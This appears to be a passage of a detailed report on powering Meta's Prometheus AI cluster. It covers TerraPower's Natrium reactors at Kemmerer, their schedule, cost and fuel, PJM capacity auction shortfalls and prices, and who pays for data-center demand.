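Power Magazine's *TerraPower's Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* calls the agreement the largest commercial commitment in the Natrium program's history. That may be true, but there have been few others to compare it with. PacifiCorp, the western utility that backed the Kemmerer plant from the start, had still not announced a contract to buy the plant's power when construction began, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026).

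### How the reactor heats a store of salt

Natrium is a sodium-cooled fast reactor, like Oklo's Aurora, but with more than four times the output. Its core produces 840 MW of heat, which the plant converts to 345 MW of electricity at about 41% efficiency.

Sodium carries heat from the reactor to molten salt, which flows to large insulated tanks in a separate part of the plant. The hot salt boils water to drive a turbine, then returns to the reactor side for reheating. The reactor can run at constant power while the turbine's output changes. When demand is low, the plant makes less steam and hot salt accumulates in the tanks. When demand rises, the plant draws on the stored salt to produce up to 500 MW.

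In 2021 PacifiCorp modeled the plant as able to produce roughly 100 to 500 MW and change its output by 8% a minute. If that means 8% of the maximum output, the plant could go from 345 to 500 MW in about four minutes.

The salt also keeps the sodium away from water. TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, said in *Nuclear startup TerraPower is moving fast. Some say too fast* (Camacho, 2026) that sodium and water are "never in the same building" at a Natrium plant. Sodium that leaks into the air can still catch fire. Russia's BN-600 reactor had 14 sodium fires in its first 17 years, though it is still producing electricity after 45 years. Katy Huff, a former head of nuclear energy at the U.S. Department of Energy, said such fires come from slow leaks and are rarely catastrophic.

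### Why a data center gains less from the storage

Meta describes the eight units as 2.8 GW of generation plus 1.2 GW of storage, or 150 MW of storage per unit. That is close to the 155 MW that storage adds when it raises a unit's output from 345 to 500 MW. This 45% increase lasts about five hours and provides about 775 MWh of extra electricity.

Because the stored heat comes from the same reactor, a unit that produced 500 MW for five hours each evening could average only about 304 MW over the other 19 hours, even with no losses.

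That trade is worthwhile on a grid where demand changes during the day. If evening power sold for $40 per MWh more than power at other hours, shifting 775 MWh every day would earn about $11 million a year. The storage is especially useful alongside solar and wind farms, because the plant can cut its output when they produce a lot and raise it when they don't.

A training cluster uses nearly as much power at night as during the day. A Natrium unit that served a constant 345 MW load would never have spare heat to store. With a load of 400 MW, a full heat store could supply the extra 55 MW for about 14 hours, after which the data center would need another source. If the reactor shut down unexpectedly, a full store could carry a 345 MW load for a little over two hours. Stored heat couldn't smooth the swings in power demand from AI training, because they are much too fast for a steam turbine to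 follow.

The storage could still benefit Meta financially if its contract covered the peak output and the plant sold that power to the grid.

Levesque told Camacho that a "four-pack" of Natrium units could support a gigawatt data center. Four units would produce 1,380 MW, or 1,035 MW with one shut down to refuel. The first pair in Meta's agreement would produce 690 MW, too little to run all of Prometheus, which may need up to 1.2 GW. Over a year, however, the pair would produce about 5.6 TWh at the 92.5% of full output that PacifiCorp assumed. A 1 GW site would probably use 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year, so two reactors could cover the cluster in Meta's yearly accounting.

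### Where the reactors might go

In January, TerraPower said the companies aimed to identify a site for the first two reactors "in the coming months". On 31 August, when it announced new suppliers for Kemmerer, TerraPower still described Meta's plants only as "in the United States by 2035".

The places that TerraPower has discussed publicly are all outside PJM:

- **Cheyenne, Wyoming.** Meta is building a data center there. Andrew Richards, TerraPower's vice president of government affairs, said that would be "favorable" for a reactor, according to Madison (2026), in *TerraPower-Meta Deal Could Bring Advanced Nuclear Plant To Cheyenne*. He also said the company was looking all over the country.
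- **Utah.** TerraPower (2025) signed a non-binding agreement with the state's energy office and a developer to look for a site.
- **Kansas.** TerraPower is exploring a plant with the state and Evergy, a local utility.

TerraPower signed the Utah and Kansas agreements before the one with Meta, and hasn't said that either plant would be for Meta.

Wyoming and Utah are on the western grid, which has only a few small links to the eastern one. A reactor in Cheyenne could supply Meta's data center there, but it would not ease Ohio's power shortage. Kansas is on the eastern grid but in a different power market from Ohio, so a plant there would help Ohio little more.

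The link between the TerraPower agreement and Prometheus is therefore undecided. If Meta picks one of these places, the link will be an accounting one, as it is with the Clinton plant in Illinois.

A site in PJM remains possible. TerraPower has designed Natrium to suit retiring coal plants, where it can reuse the grid connection, and the region has many of those. A reactor that could not take over an existing connection would have to go through PJM's interconnection process, which could take longer than building the reactor.

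*Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026) mentions a data center project called Prometheus Hyperscale in Uinta County, Wyoming, south of Kemmerer. Despite the similar name, it has no connection with Meta's Prometheus cluster.

### The first plant, at Kemmerer

Kemmerer is the best available evidence on how long a Natrium plant takes to build. Its expected date has moved several times.

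| When the estimate appeared | Expected date | Context |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Operating within seven years | Federal funding award |
| November 2021 | Operating in 2028 | Choice of Kemmerer as the preferred site |
| April 2023 | Complete in 2030 | Delay blamed mainly on the supply of HALEU |
| February 2026 | Operating in 2032 | Camacho's report |
| August 2026 | Complete in 2030 | TerraPower's press releases |
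| September 2026 | In service in 2031 | TerraPower's response to losing its contractor |

Some of the recent disagreement over dates may come from the gap between finishing a plant and operating it. But TerraPower's subsidiary has told the NRC that it expects to complete construction by February 2031, so 2030 is no longer the expected completion date. Levesque also gave 2031 in an interview for *Gates-backed TerraPower targets British nuclear power plant start by 2034* (Twidale, 2026). The plant is now about three years behind the 2028 date, and the most difficult construction is still to come.

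TerraPower applied for a construction permit in March 2024 and received it on 4 March 2026. NRC staff had expected to finish their safety evaluation in August 2026 but completed it in December 2025. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, told Camacho that the staff could have finished so quickly only by ignoring serious safety issues or leaving them for the operating license. The NRC concluded that the application met its requirements. If the NRC did leave difficult questions for later, they could delay the plant after TerraPower has spent most of the money.

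TerraPower doesn't yet have that operating license. According to Power Magazine, it will apply after construction ends in February 2031. But companies can apply while still building, and TerraPower will probably have to if it wants to operate the plant in 2031.

### A change of contractor

Bechtel, the lead contractor, left the project in September 2026, five months after construction officially began. Bechtel had finished building the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, so TerraPower lost the company with the most recent experience of completing new reactors in the United States.

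According to Meadows, the two companies couldn't agree on terms for the next phase. Bechtel told World Nuclear News that by then it had finished the outside of a building for testing sodium equipment, ordered major components and begun foundation work for the reactor (*Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). It is staying to complete the sodium building. TerraPower said it would seek new bids for the main contract and keep to its schedule with the subcontractors already on site. Bleizeffer (2026) reported in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* that site work was continuing.

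TerraPower had not named a replacement for Bechtel by 13 October. Kemmerer has about 2,400 residents and expects more than 1,600 workers at the peak of construction, but Bechtel left before choosing a company to house the workers. One bidder's option on city land expires on 8 December unless the council extends it. The subcontractors may be able to keep the early work on schedule, but a new lead contractor will need time to check the design, agree on a price and hire staff. A delay beyond 2031 now seems more likely than not.

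### What Kemmerer will cost

TerraPower puts the cost at about $4 billion, with the federal government paying up to half. In March, Fortune (2026) reported "up to $4 billion." A cost of $4 billion is about $11,600 per kilowatt of steady output, compared with $5,000 before fuel for the first two Socrates gas plants and about $16,000 for Vogtle.

Levesque gave the same $4 billion estimate in November 2021. Since then the schedule has slipped by about three years and construction prices have risen, so the final cost will probably be higher. The new contract should give a better estimate.

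Levesque expects later reactors to cost less than half as much, while a 2023 Energy Department report that he recommended as a guide suggests a 40% reduction. Starting from $4 billion, a unit would then cost about $2.0 billion or $2.4 billion, and eight would cost $16 billion to $19 billion. Meta's funding for early development therefore probably covers only a small part of the total.

Levesque has also told the news service News From The States that Natrium will compete with combined-cycle gas plants, but for Britain he promised Twidale only that the power would cost less than £100 ($135) per MWh. That limit is well above the $80 to $110 per MWh that Meta seems to be paying for Vistra's uprates, although costs in the two countries may differ.

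### Where the fuel will come from

Natrium reactors need HALEU throughout their lives, and TerraPower has had to help create a supply chain for it. ASP Isotopes, which plans to build an enrichment plant in South Africa, has a preliminary agreement to supply the first load of fuel for Kemmerer. TerraPower agreed to lend ASP Isotopes part of the construction cost and to buy all the plant's HALEU for ten years from 2028. TerraPower also works with Centrus, the Ohio enrichment company that is to supply Oklo, and received an allocation of HALEU from the Energy Department in 2025.

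Framatome, a French nuclear company, is developing a process in Washington state to turn the enriched uranium into metal. It has made its first metal pieces, but the pilot line uses ordinary or depleted uranium instead of HALEU. Global Nuclear Fuel would then make the finished fuel in North Carolina.

A delay at any of these stages could leave a completed reactor without fuel. The risk is greater for Meta's units, because eight more reactors would need far more HALEU than Kemmerer, and TerraPower hasn't announced a dedicated supply for them.

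### Can the first pair deliver by 2032?

TerraPower expects the Kemmerer plant to take almost seven years from permit application to the end of construction. If TerraPower chose a site for Meta's first two reactors soon and applied for a permit in mid-2027, then at the same pace they would be finished in mid-2034.

To finish two reactors by the end of 2032, TerraPower would have to save about a year and a half compared with Kemmerer. An 18-month permit review, the limit President Trump set for the NRC in 2025, would save about six months. Construction would then have to take no more than four years, compared with nearly five at Kemmerer, and TerraPower would have to build both reactors at once.

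TerraPower has several reasons to expect later units to take less time. It has finished the basic design, which Levesque said took a thousand people more than three years. The NRC has already reviewed that design, so a second application can focus more on the new site. TerraPower also has suppliers for the main components, and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai has agreed to prepare for serial production, according to gCaptain.

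In August 2026, TerraPower chose Hyundai Engineering & Construction, a separate Korean company, to build up to eight future Natrium units (TerraPower, 2026). The contractor is to guarantee the completion date, price and performance, which should make it easier for TerraPower to borrow. Meta's agreement also covers up to eight units, but TerraPower hasn't said they are the same reactors, and some of those Hyundai builds could be abroad. Hyundai Motor Group describes the arrangement as a right to serve as the contractor, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will order the plants.

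The savings in design and licensing are believable because TerraPower won't have to repeat much of that work. Faster construction is less certain. Richards said the lessons from Kemmerer would apply to all eight of Meta's reactors, but Hyundai will learn less from Kemmerer if another company builds it. To meet the 2032 date, TerraPower would also have to start building the first pair around 2029, about two years before Kemmerer is due to operate. It could apply what it had learned about pouring concrete and installing equipment, but any fault that appeared only once Kemmerer was running might already be built into Meta's reactors.

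The first pair is therefore more likely to deliver power in 2034 or later than in 2032. The other six are due by 2035, so TerraPower would have to begin most of them before the first pair was running. Meta has little reason to exercise its rights that early unless it will accept the risk of building a fleet before the design has proved reliable.

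## The shortage of generating capacity in PJM

About two thirds of the nuclear power in Meta's agreements doesn't exist yet. Until it does, the parts of Prometheus that run on grid power depend on a region with too few power plants. In July 2026, PJM's capacity auction for June 2028 through May 2029 fell 6,831 MW short of its requirement, which is more than the capacity of five reactors the size of Perry. According to PJM, the previous auction was the first to fall short since it created the auction in 2007.

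### How the auction sets a price

PJM starts by forecasting the highest demand in the delivery year, which runs from June to May. For 2028/29 it forecast 165,954 MW. PJM then adds a reserve margin, because some plants will be broken down when demand peaks and the weather may be worse than expected. It sets the margin so that the region should run short of power no more than once in ten years. For 2028/29 the margin was 20%, so PJM wanted plants with a combined full output of about 199,100 MW.

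Next, PJM discounts each plant's capacity according to how much it expects the plant to contribute when the grid is under the most strain. A solar farm produces nothing before dawn on a winter morning, and a gas plant may lose its fuel supply in a hard freeze. The plant's owner can sell only this discounted amount, called accredited capacity. On average, each megawatt of full output counted for 0.78 MW in the July auction. PJM discounts its target in the same proportion, which gave a requirement of 156,013 MW. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) applies the same steps to the next auction.

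Some utilities meet their customers' capacity needs with their own plants and stay out of the auction, so PJM subtracts their share of demand. Other owners offer their accredited capacity at the lowest price they will accept. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and compares the running total with a demand curve, which shows the price it will pay falling as capacity grows. The auction price is where the offers meet the curve. Every accepted plant receives that price, even if its owner would have taken less. Prices can be higher in areas that can't import enough power.

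A temporary cap and floor, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, limit the auction price. In July the cap was $325 per MW per day and the floor was $175. For the next auction they rise to $337.83 and $181.91 because PJM has lowered the accredited share of a standard new gas plant's full output from 79% to 76%. At the cap, such a plant would still earn $256.75 a day for each megawatt of full output, the same maximum payment as in every auction so far.

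A customer that uses 1,000 MW when demand on the grid peaks needs 1,200 MW of power plants with the reserve margin, which count as 940 MW after the discount. At the July price, the yearly cost is 940 × $325 × 365, or about $112 million. Without either adjustment, the cost for 1,000 MW would be $119 million, so the discount lowers the cost slightly more than the reserve margin raises it.

The real bill would be about $106 million, because PJM bought nearly 5% less capacity than it required and customers pay only for what it buys. That adds $12 to the cost of each MWh for a data center running at a constant 1 GW. At the 2024/25 price, the same customer would have paid about $12 million for the year.

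### Five auctions from surplus to shortage

The prices and total costs in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The requirements for earlier years appear in Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, and in PJM's *2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters*. The first two surpluses are estimates based on the reserve margins PJM reported.

| Delivery year | Auction | Price per MW per day | Temporary cap | Requirement | Surplus or shortfall | Total cost |
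|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | None | 164,108 MW | About 8,000 MW over | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | None | 144,450 MW | About 900 MW over | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | $329.17 | 146,105 MW | 139 MW over | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | $333.44 | 152,400 MW | 6,517 MW short | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 | $325.00 | 156,013 MW | 6,831 MW short | $16.4 billion |
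| 2029/30 | Scheduled for December 2026 | | $337.83 | 158,712 MW | | |

The price rose more than ninefold between the first two auctions in the table. The total cost rose almost sevenfold, partly because Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, had joined the auction after previously supplying its own capacity.

Energy Central's *PJM’s latest capacity auction* reports that the 2026/27 auction itself came up 208.7 MW short, and that PJM had a surplus only because it counted 347.7 MW of extra capacity from the self-supplying utilities. For 2027/28, PJM's first figures implied a shortfall of 6,623 MW, which PJM later revised to 6,517 MW.

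The capacity PJM has bought for 2028/29 still exceeds forecast peak demand by 14.7%, so the shortfall doesn't mean that PJM expects blackouts on ordinary days. In its report on the July auction, PJM wrote that it would have to operate "with slimmer reserves and greater level of risk". Blackouts are most likely if many power plants break down during extreme weather.

The cap has saved customers billions of dollars. When PJM reran the July auction without the cap and floor, the price came to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago. The total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher, yet PJM would have gained only 77 MW, because almost every plant that could run all year had already sold its capacity. The independent market monitor estimated savings of $13.1 billion for the two previous auctions, according to Utility Dive. The cap's long-term effect is harder to measure. PJM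 warns that the cap can reduce investment in new plants, but the simulation doesn't measure this because it uses the offers that owners actually made.

PJM had planned a separate "backstop" procurement to fill the gap for 2028/29, with offers due between 30 September and 21 October 2026. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the procurement (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

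The regular auction for 2029/30 is also in dispute. On 19 November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that the market monitor and state consumer advocates wanted PJM to postpone it. They argued that holding it in December could cost consumers billions unnecessarily. PJM plans to hold the following auction, for 2030/31, in May 2027, according to OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*.

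The December auction will probably fall further short unless owners offer many more plants. If they offer the same plants and the ratings don't change, the gap will grow to about 9,500 MW. If the ratings drop in line with the regional average, it will be closer to 12,700 MW. In a presentation to PJM's members, Rocha-Garrido (2026) also described 2029/30 as "tighter" and attributed this mainly to the higher forecast of peak demand.

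### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centers have added to the cost of each auction. It recalculates each result using the plant owners' actual offers and a demand forecast that excludes data centers, then attributes the difference in total cost to the data centers.

| Delivery year | Actual cost | Cost attributed to data centers | Share of actual cost |
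|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| Total | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, gave Utility Dive the figures for the latest auction and the total. The monitor has also reported that data centers increased the cost for 2026/27 by 82%. Both this percentage and the 45% describe the same $7.3 billion, which is 82% of what the auction would have cost without data centers and 45% of what it actually cost.

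The share can fall even if data centers matter as much as before, because once the price reaches the cap, more demand adds to the shortfall instead of raising the price. Meanwhile, the estimated cost without data centers has risen from about $5.4 billion to $10.1 billion. The monitor says its estimate for 2026/27 would have been higher without the cap.

The method could also make the estimates too high. It removes all data centers, including those that have been on the grid for years, so it doesn't isolate the recent boom in AI. It also assumes that owners would have offered the same plants in a region without data centers. With lower demand and lower prices, some of those plants would probably have closed. The estimates therefore better reflect what data centers add in the short term than what the region would have looked like if nobody had built them.

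Even by the monitor's figures, data centers account for only part of the increase. Without them, the latest auction would still have cost $10.1 billion, which implies a price of at least $200 per MW per day, about seven times the price for 2024/25.

### Why supply hasn't kept up

Plant closures account for part of the rest. PJM counted about 198,700 MW of generation inside its region for the 2021/22 auction and 186,100 MW for 2025/26. When the price jumped in 2024, T&D World's *PJM Interconnection’s Capacity Auction Secures Resources to Meet RTO Reliability Requirement* (2024) attributed the drop in supply mainly to retirements. The total has since risen to 193,400 MW, but much of the new generation is probably solar, which PJM credits with only a small part of its full output. Coal plant owners offered 3,541 MW less accredited capacity in the July 2026 auction than in the previous one, mostly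 because of planned retirements.

Power companies blame the shortage on low prices in earlier years. In a statement published as pv magazine's *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*, generators complained of "years of artificially low prices that discouraged development". At $28.92 per megawatt-day, a plant earned about $10,600 a year for each megawatt of accredited capacity, compared with nearly $119,000 at the latest price. Whether the earlier prices were artificially low is debatable, since PJM had a large surplus of capacity at the time.

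High prices have brought few new plants so far. New plants and expansions of existing ones contributed 2,668 MW in the July 2025 auction, 774 MW that December and 525 MW in July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. The forecast of peak demand rose by almost 12,100 MW over the same three auctions.

Developers have long complained that PJM takes too long to approve new connections. PJM answers that it has worked through most of the backlog, and its *Letter From the Board* states that it had processed about 170 GW of projects by the end of 2025, with 30 GW left. In July 2025, PJM (2025) said developers had approval for more than 46 GW that they hadn't built, and cited problems with permits, supply chains and financing. Both sides may be right, because a project that waits years for approval can lose its place in a turbine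 manufacturer's order book or become too expensive to build.

PJM also normally holds its capacity auctions more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the December 2025 auction only about 18 months ahead and the July 2026 auction about 23 months ahead. Most developers who see a high price in these auctions cannot order turbines and finish a plant in time to sell capacity for that year.

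A price that lasts one year also gives weak support for investing in a plant that must earn money for decades. At the cap, the standard gas plant would receive about $93,700 a year for each megawatt of full output. The first two Socrates plants cost about $3.6 million per megawatt, including their spare machines, so those payments would recover less than 3% of that cost each year. The owner of a grid plant also earns money from selling energy, but would have to borrow against unpredictable prices. Meta's ten-year contracts remove much of this uncertainty for Williams.

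*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), by New Jersey's utility regulator, adds that investors are reluctant because they don't know how fast data centers will grow or how PJM will change the market. The cap increases their doubts because governments and regulators could intervene again whenever prices rise. An analyst told Utility Dive that the region was heading for "an intervention doom loop", in which each measure to hold down prices makes the next one more likely.

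### The dispute over plant ratings

Until the auction for 2024/25, PJM rated ordinary power plants by how often they broke down. On average they were unavailable about 5% of the time, so they could sell about 95% of their full output. PJM then switched to a method that estimates how much each plant would help when shortages are most likely, with more weight on extreme weather. The average rating fell to about 80%.

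Lower ratings don't create a shortage by themselves, because PJM lowers its requirement as well. The requirement for 2025/26 therefore fell by nearly 20,000 MW from the previous year, even though forecast demand had risen. But PJM also raised the reserve margin from 14.7% to 17.8% as it gave more weight to bad weather. That change increased the power plant capacity needed by about 4,800 MW, more than the roughly 3,700 MW added by that year's growth in forecast demand.

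Changes in plant ratings can also look like changes in supply. PJM bought 3,733 MW more accredited capacity in its July 2026 auction than in the previous one, mainly because it had raised plant ratings and owners had withheld less capacity. New plants supplied only a small part of the increase.

The market monitor criticized the new ratings after the price jumped in 2024. PJM (2024) replied that the monitor was ignoring some of its own earlier recommendations. PJM also said the price would have reached the maximum across the whole region under the alternative.

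Two years later, the research firm SemiAnalysis made a broader criticism in *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The firm says it spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. It estimates that errors in the model cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. It blames higher bills mainly on the model and the auction's design, whereas the monitor emphasizes data centers.

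The two explanations overlap. A stricter reserve margin costs little when there is a large surplus, but much more once data centers have used it up. SemiAnalysis sells energy data and forecasts, including records of power orders for data centers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But PJM's own figures confirm that its choice of reserve margin can matter as much as a year of demand growth.

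### Is the demand forecast too high?

PJM's forecast of peak demand for 2029/30 is 171,916 MW, up 5,963 MW from the forecast for the year before. In the auction for 2024/25, PJM used a forecast of 150,640 MW, so the increase over five delivery years is 21,276 MW, or 14%. Actual demand peaked at about 160,000 MW in June 2025.

PJM's board expects up to 30 GW of new demand by 2030, and PJM told FERC that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

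Central Ohio is part of this growth, and AEP Ohio's agreements with data centers already total nearly 18 GW. In the December auction, PJM will for the first time treat its western zones, including AEP's, as an area that may need a separate price. It made the change because forecast peaks there have risen sharply and the area may need to import much more power in an emergency. AEP's zone is the largest source of demand response, in which customers are paid to cut their use when power is scarce. It supplied 1,220 MW in the July auction, about 17% of the total.

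Critics argue that the forecasts count data centers that no one will build. The fall in requests to AEP Ohio supports this. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter from the state's advocate for utility customers, also reports that Exelon, which owns utilities in several PJM states, cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW in about seven months. Local opposition to data centers could lower the numbers further.

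The timing of the next auction strengthens this argument. PJM is checking requests from large customers more strictly for its 2027 forecast, which it should finish in February. If it holds the auction in December, it will base the target on the older forecast and may learn two months later that that forecast was too high. Maryland's advocate asked PJM to adjust the target before the auction if new information justified it.

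But a modest correction to the forecast might not save customers anything. The shortfall in July corresponds to about 7,300 MW of peak demand. If PJM had lowered its forecast by 5,000 MW, the shortfall would have been smaller, but PJM would still have bought nearly everything on offer at the cap, and customers would have paid the same total. To reduce the price, PJM would have had to lower its forecast by more than the full 7,300 MW. If the gap grows as expected in December, the correction would have to exceed 10,000 MW. This helps explain why the monitor wants to take data centers out of the main auction instead of only checking the forecast more carefully.

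If PJM forecasts too little demand and buys too little capacity, the region will have less protection against blackouts if the data centers arrive anyway, and developers can't build the missing plants in time. Buying too much capacity makes customers overpay for a year.

### Emergency powers and old plants

The strain has already led the federal government to intervene. During an unexpected heat wave in May 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy gave PJM permission to curtail data centers and other large users, according to Energy Central, though that doesn't mean PJM cut anyone off. Many plants close for maintenance in spring, so the grid can run short well before demand reaches its summer peak. An adequate annual reserve margin doesn't guarantee that enough plants will be available in a particular week.

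The department has also kept old plants open. In May 2025, as Constellation was about to retire Eddystone Units 3 and 4, the department ordered the company to keep them available under the emergency provision of the Federal Power Act, section 202(c). The two units, near Philadelphia, burn oil and gas and can produce 760 MW together. Such orders last up to 90 days, and the department later renewed this one. PJM's *Board Communications* lists two June 2025 letters about the order, which led PJM to hold a fast-track process with its members.

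PJM can also pay an owner to delay closing a plant that the local grid still needs. In the July auction, it entered some of these plants at a price of zero, so they counted toward the region's supply. Customers who pay to keep them open will receive the auction revenue as a credit.

These measures give PJM more time, but old units tend to break down more often and cost more to run. Eddystone's 760 MW would cover only about a tenth of the July shortfall even if PJM counted its full output.

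### Prometheus as a share of the problem

A gigawatt is a small part of PJM's total demand but a noticeable part of one year's growth.

| Compared with | Size | 1 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand in 2029/30 | 171,916 MW | 0.6% |
| Increase in the forecast from 2028/29 to 2029/30 | 5,963 MW | 17% |
| Increase in the forecast since 2024/25 | 21,276 MW | 5% |
| Growth PJM anticipates by 2030 | Up to 30,000 MW | At least 3% |
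| July shortfall, converted to peak demand | About 7,300 MW | 14% |

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others are also building at a similar scale in the region, so Prometheus alone could not have caused the shortage, and canceling it would not end it.

These shares also overstate Prometheus's current effect, because only part of the cluster uses the grid. Its grid-connected buildings could draw an estimated 440 MW in January 2026, or about 0.3% of PJM's forecast peak. At the July price, capacity for that much demand would cost nearly $50 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of Meta's GPUs, so high capacity prices are unlikely to make Meta use less power.

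Another large data center can't raise PJM's capacity auction price while that price is at its cap. Jesse Jenkins's warning that Prometheus would raise prices still applies to energy prices, which aren't limited by a cap at current levels. The cluster also reduces the region's reserves. The Vistra contracts don't change this in the near term, because PJM already counts the Perry and Davis-Besse nuclear plants in its supply.

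### What the disconnected gas plants change

The gas plants at New Albany keep load off the grid. PJM doesn't have to find capacity for buildings that can't draw on its network, so Meta owes no capacity charges for them. If Meta had connected those buildings to the grid and they used the full 1,150 MW that Williams has promised from its four plants, PJM would have needed about 1,080 MW more accredited capacity, and the July shortfall would have been about 16% larger.

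Powering the cluster from isolated plants is clearly better for other customers than adding the same load to the grid with no new supply. But the region would gain more if the plants were connected, because customers who share reserves need fewer spare generators. Serving 1,150 MW of demand on the grid would require about 1,380 MW of generating capacity, compared with nearly 1,600 MW at the four isolated plants.

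The generating equipment at New Albany comes from an industry that already has long waiting lists. Williams uses small industrial turbines and piston engines, so it doesn't compete directly for the very large turbines in combined-cycle plants. But manufacturers of large and small turbines need similar heat-resistant parts, and every plant needs transformers, switchgear and experienced construction crews. If data center companies pay more for faster delivery, developers of plants that supply the grid may have to wait longer or pay more too. Companies that avoid PJM's grid could therefore be causing some of the equipment shortage that PJM describes.

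The plants also compete for gas. The four would burn about 0.27 billion cubic feet a day at full promised output, less than 1% of what the Marcellus and Utica formations produce. Meta's plants alone should have little effect on the regional price, though many similar projects could raise it. Gas plants often set the price of electricity in PJM, so a higher gas price would raise household electricity bills even if every new data center stayed off the grid.

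Pipeline space is a more immediate concern on very cold days, when homes need gas for heating and power plants need it to meet high electricity demand. A new plant with its own supply line still draws on the interstate pipelines that feed that line. If those pipelines are full, gas that goes to New Albany isn't available to plants that supply the grid.

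## Who pays for the new demand and who is cut off first

Meta pays its own electricity bills, but a large new customer can also raise the price that everyone else pays, and Meta's bills don't include that increase. When Meta announced the nuclear agreements in January 2026, it wrote, "We pay the full costs for energy used by our data centers," and added that consumers therefore don't bear these expenses.

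### What Meta's payments cover

| Cost | Does Meta pay it? |
|---|---|
| Energy | Yes, both from the grid and from the gas plants |
| Capacity | Its own share, for the buildings on the grid |
| Local wires | Mostly, through AEP Ohio's charges |
| Regional transmission | Its own share, but not the full cost of new lines that data centers make necessary |
| Higher market prices for other customers | No |

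The claim is strongest for the buildings beside the gas plants. Meta's contract with Williams has to cover the cost of the fuel, machines and spare units, and other electricity customers pay nothing toward them.

Capacity for the older buildings' 440 MW costs nearly $50 million a year at the July auction price. Transmission adds roughly $30 million, at the rate implied by the Data Center Coalition's figures in the AEP Ohio case. Much of the existing network's cost is fixed, and 440 MW is about 5% of AEP Ohio's peak, so Meta's payments cover a small part of what other customers would otherwise have paid for it.

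PJM spreads half the cost of new regional lines of 500 kV and above across all its customers according to their share of peak demand, and charges the other half to the areas that use the line. If AEP has to build a 765 kV line because of data centers around Columbus, a household in New Jersey may pay a little toward it, and a household in Columbus will pay more. AEP Ohio's minimum charges reduce the risk that data centers leave before they have paid their share, but they don't make data centers pay for the whole line.

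The largest gap in Meta's claim is the effect on market prices. When demand rises, PJM runs more expensive plants, and the last plant it needs sets the price for all the electricity sold at that moment. PJM's customers use about 800 TWh a year, so an increase of 10 cents per MWh would cost them about $80 million a year.

Every buyer of electricity raises the price for other buyers, and sellers don't normally charge a customer for this. The extra money households pay goes to the owners of power plants, who may build more. Meta's contracts with Vistra don't compensate households, since any premium goes to Vistra, which already benefits from high prices.

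The uprates could eventually offset nearly all of the older buildings' demand, but Vistra doesn't expect to finish the last one until 2034. PJM needs about 414 MW of accredited capacity to serve 440 MW of peak demand. If it credits the 433 MW of uprates at about 95%, its usual rating for reactors, they will supply about 411 MW.

### How the capacity price reaches an Ohio household

Households pay for capacity through their electricity rates, because the companies that sell them electricity must pay for it. AEP Ohio's auctions for its default supply set a single price that covers both energy and capacity. New default rates start each June, when PJM's delivery year begins.

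A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month and draws 2.5 kW when regional demand peaks would have paid about $2.50 a month for capacity at the 2024/25 auction price. That cost rose to about $19 in June 2025 and $23 in June 2026, and it will be about $22 in 2028/29. AEP Ohio buys its default supply in several rounds, so the increases may reach customers more gradually. Their bills also change with energy prices and the cost of the power lines.

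Ohioans paid an average of $42 a month more for electricity in late 2025 than in 2021, according to a report by state energy assistance directors. Chapman cites the report to argue that residents are paying for data centers, and also blames higher natural gas prices. Higher capacity prices explain less of the increase than the jump in recent auctions suggests, because the 2024/25 price was unusually low. In 2021/22, the price was $140 per MW per day, which would have cost the example household about $12 a month. That monthly cost has since risen by about $8, less than a fifth of the $42.

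The market monitor estimates that data centers accounted for 63% of the capacity cost in 2025/26, or about $12 a month for this household. Prometheus accounts for a small part of that.

Larger estimates of bill increases need more caution. Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction* cites a projection by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that average bills could rise by about $70 a month by 2028. Capacity charges alone would add that much to the example household's bill only if the capacity price reached about $1,000 per MW per day, three times the current cap. The same article reports that the 2025/26 auction added $10 a month for customers of Pepco, the utility in Washington, D.C., so even the example may be a little high for a small home.

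The article attributes $6.2 billion of the estimated $6.5 billion cost for 2027/28 to data centers that didn't exist when the auction took place. If companies cancel those projects, other customers will still have paid prices that reflect the projects' expected demand.

### The main rules and proposals

FERC regulates the wholesale market and interstate transmission that supply a data center, while states regulate the local utility and its rates. This division has shaped most of the decisions on large users in PJM.

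| Rule or proposal | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FERC's order on users beside power plants | Approved, with PJM still revising some terms |
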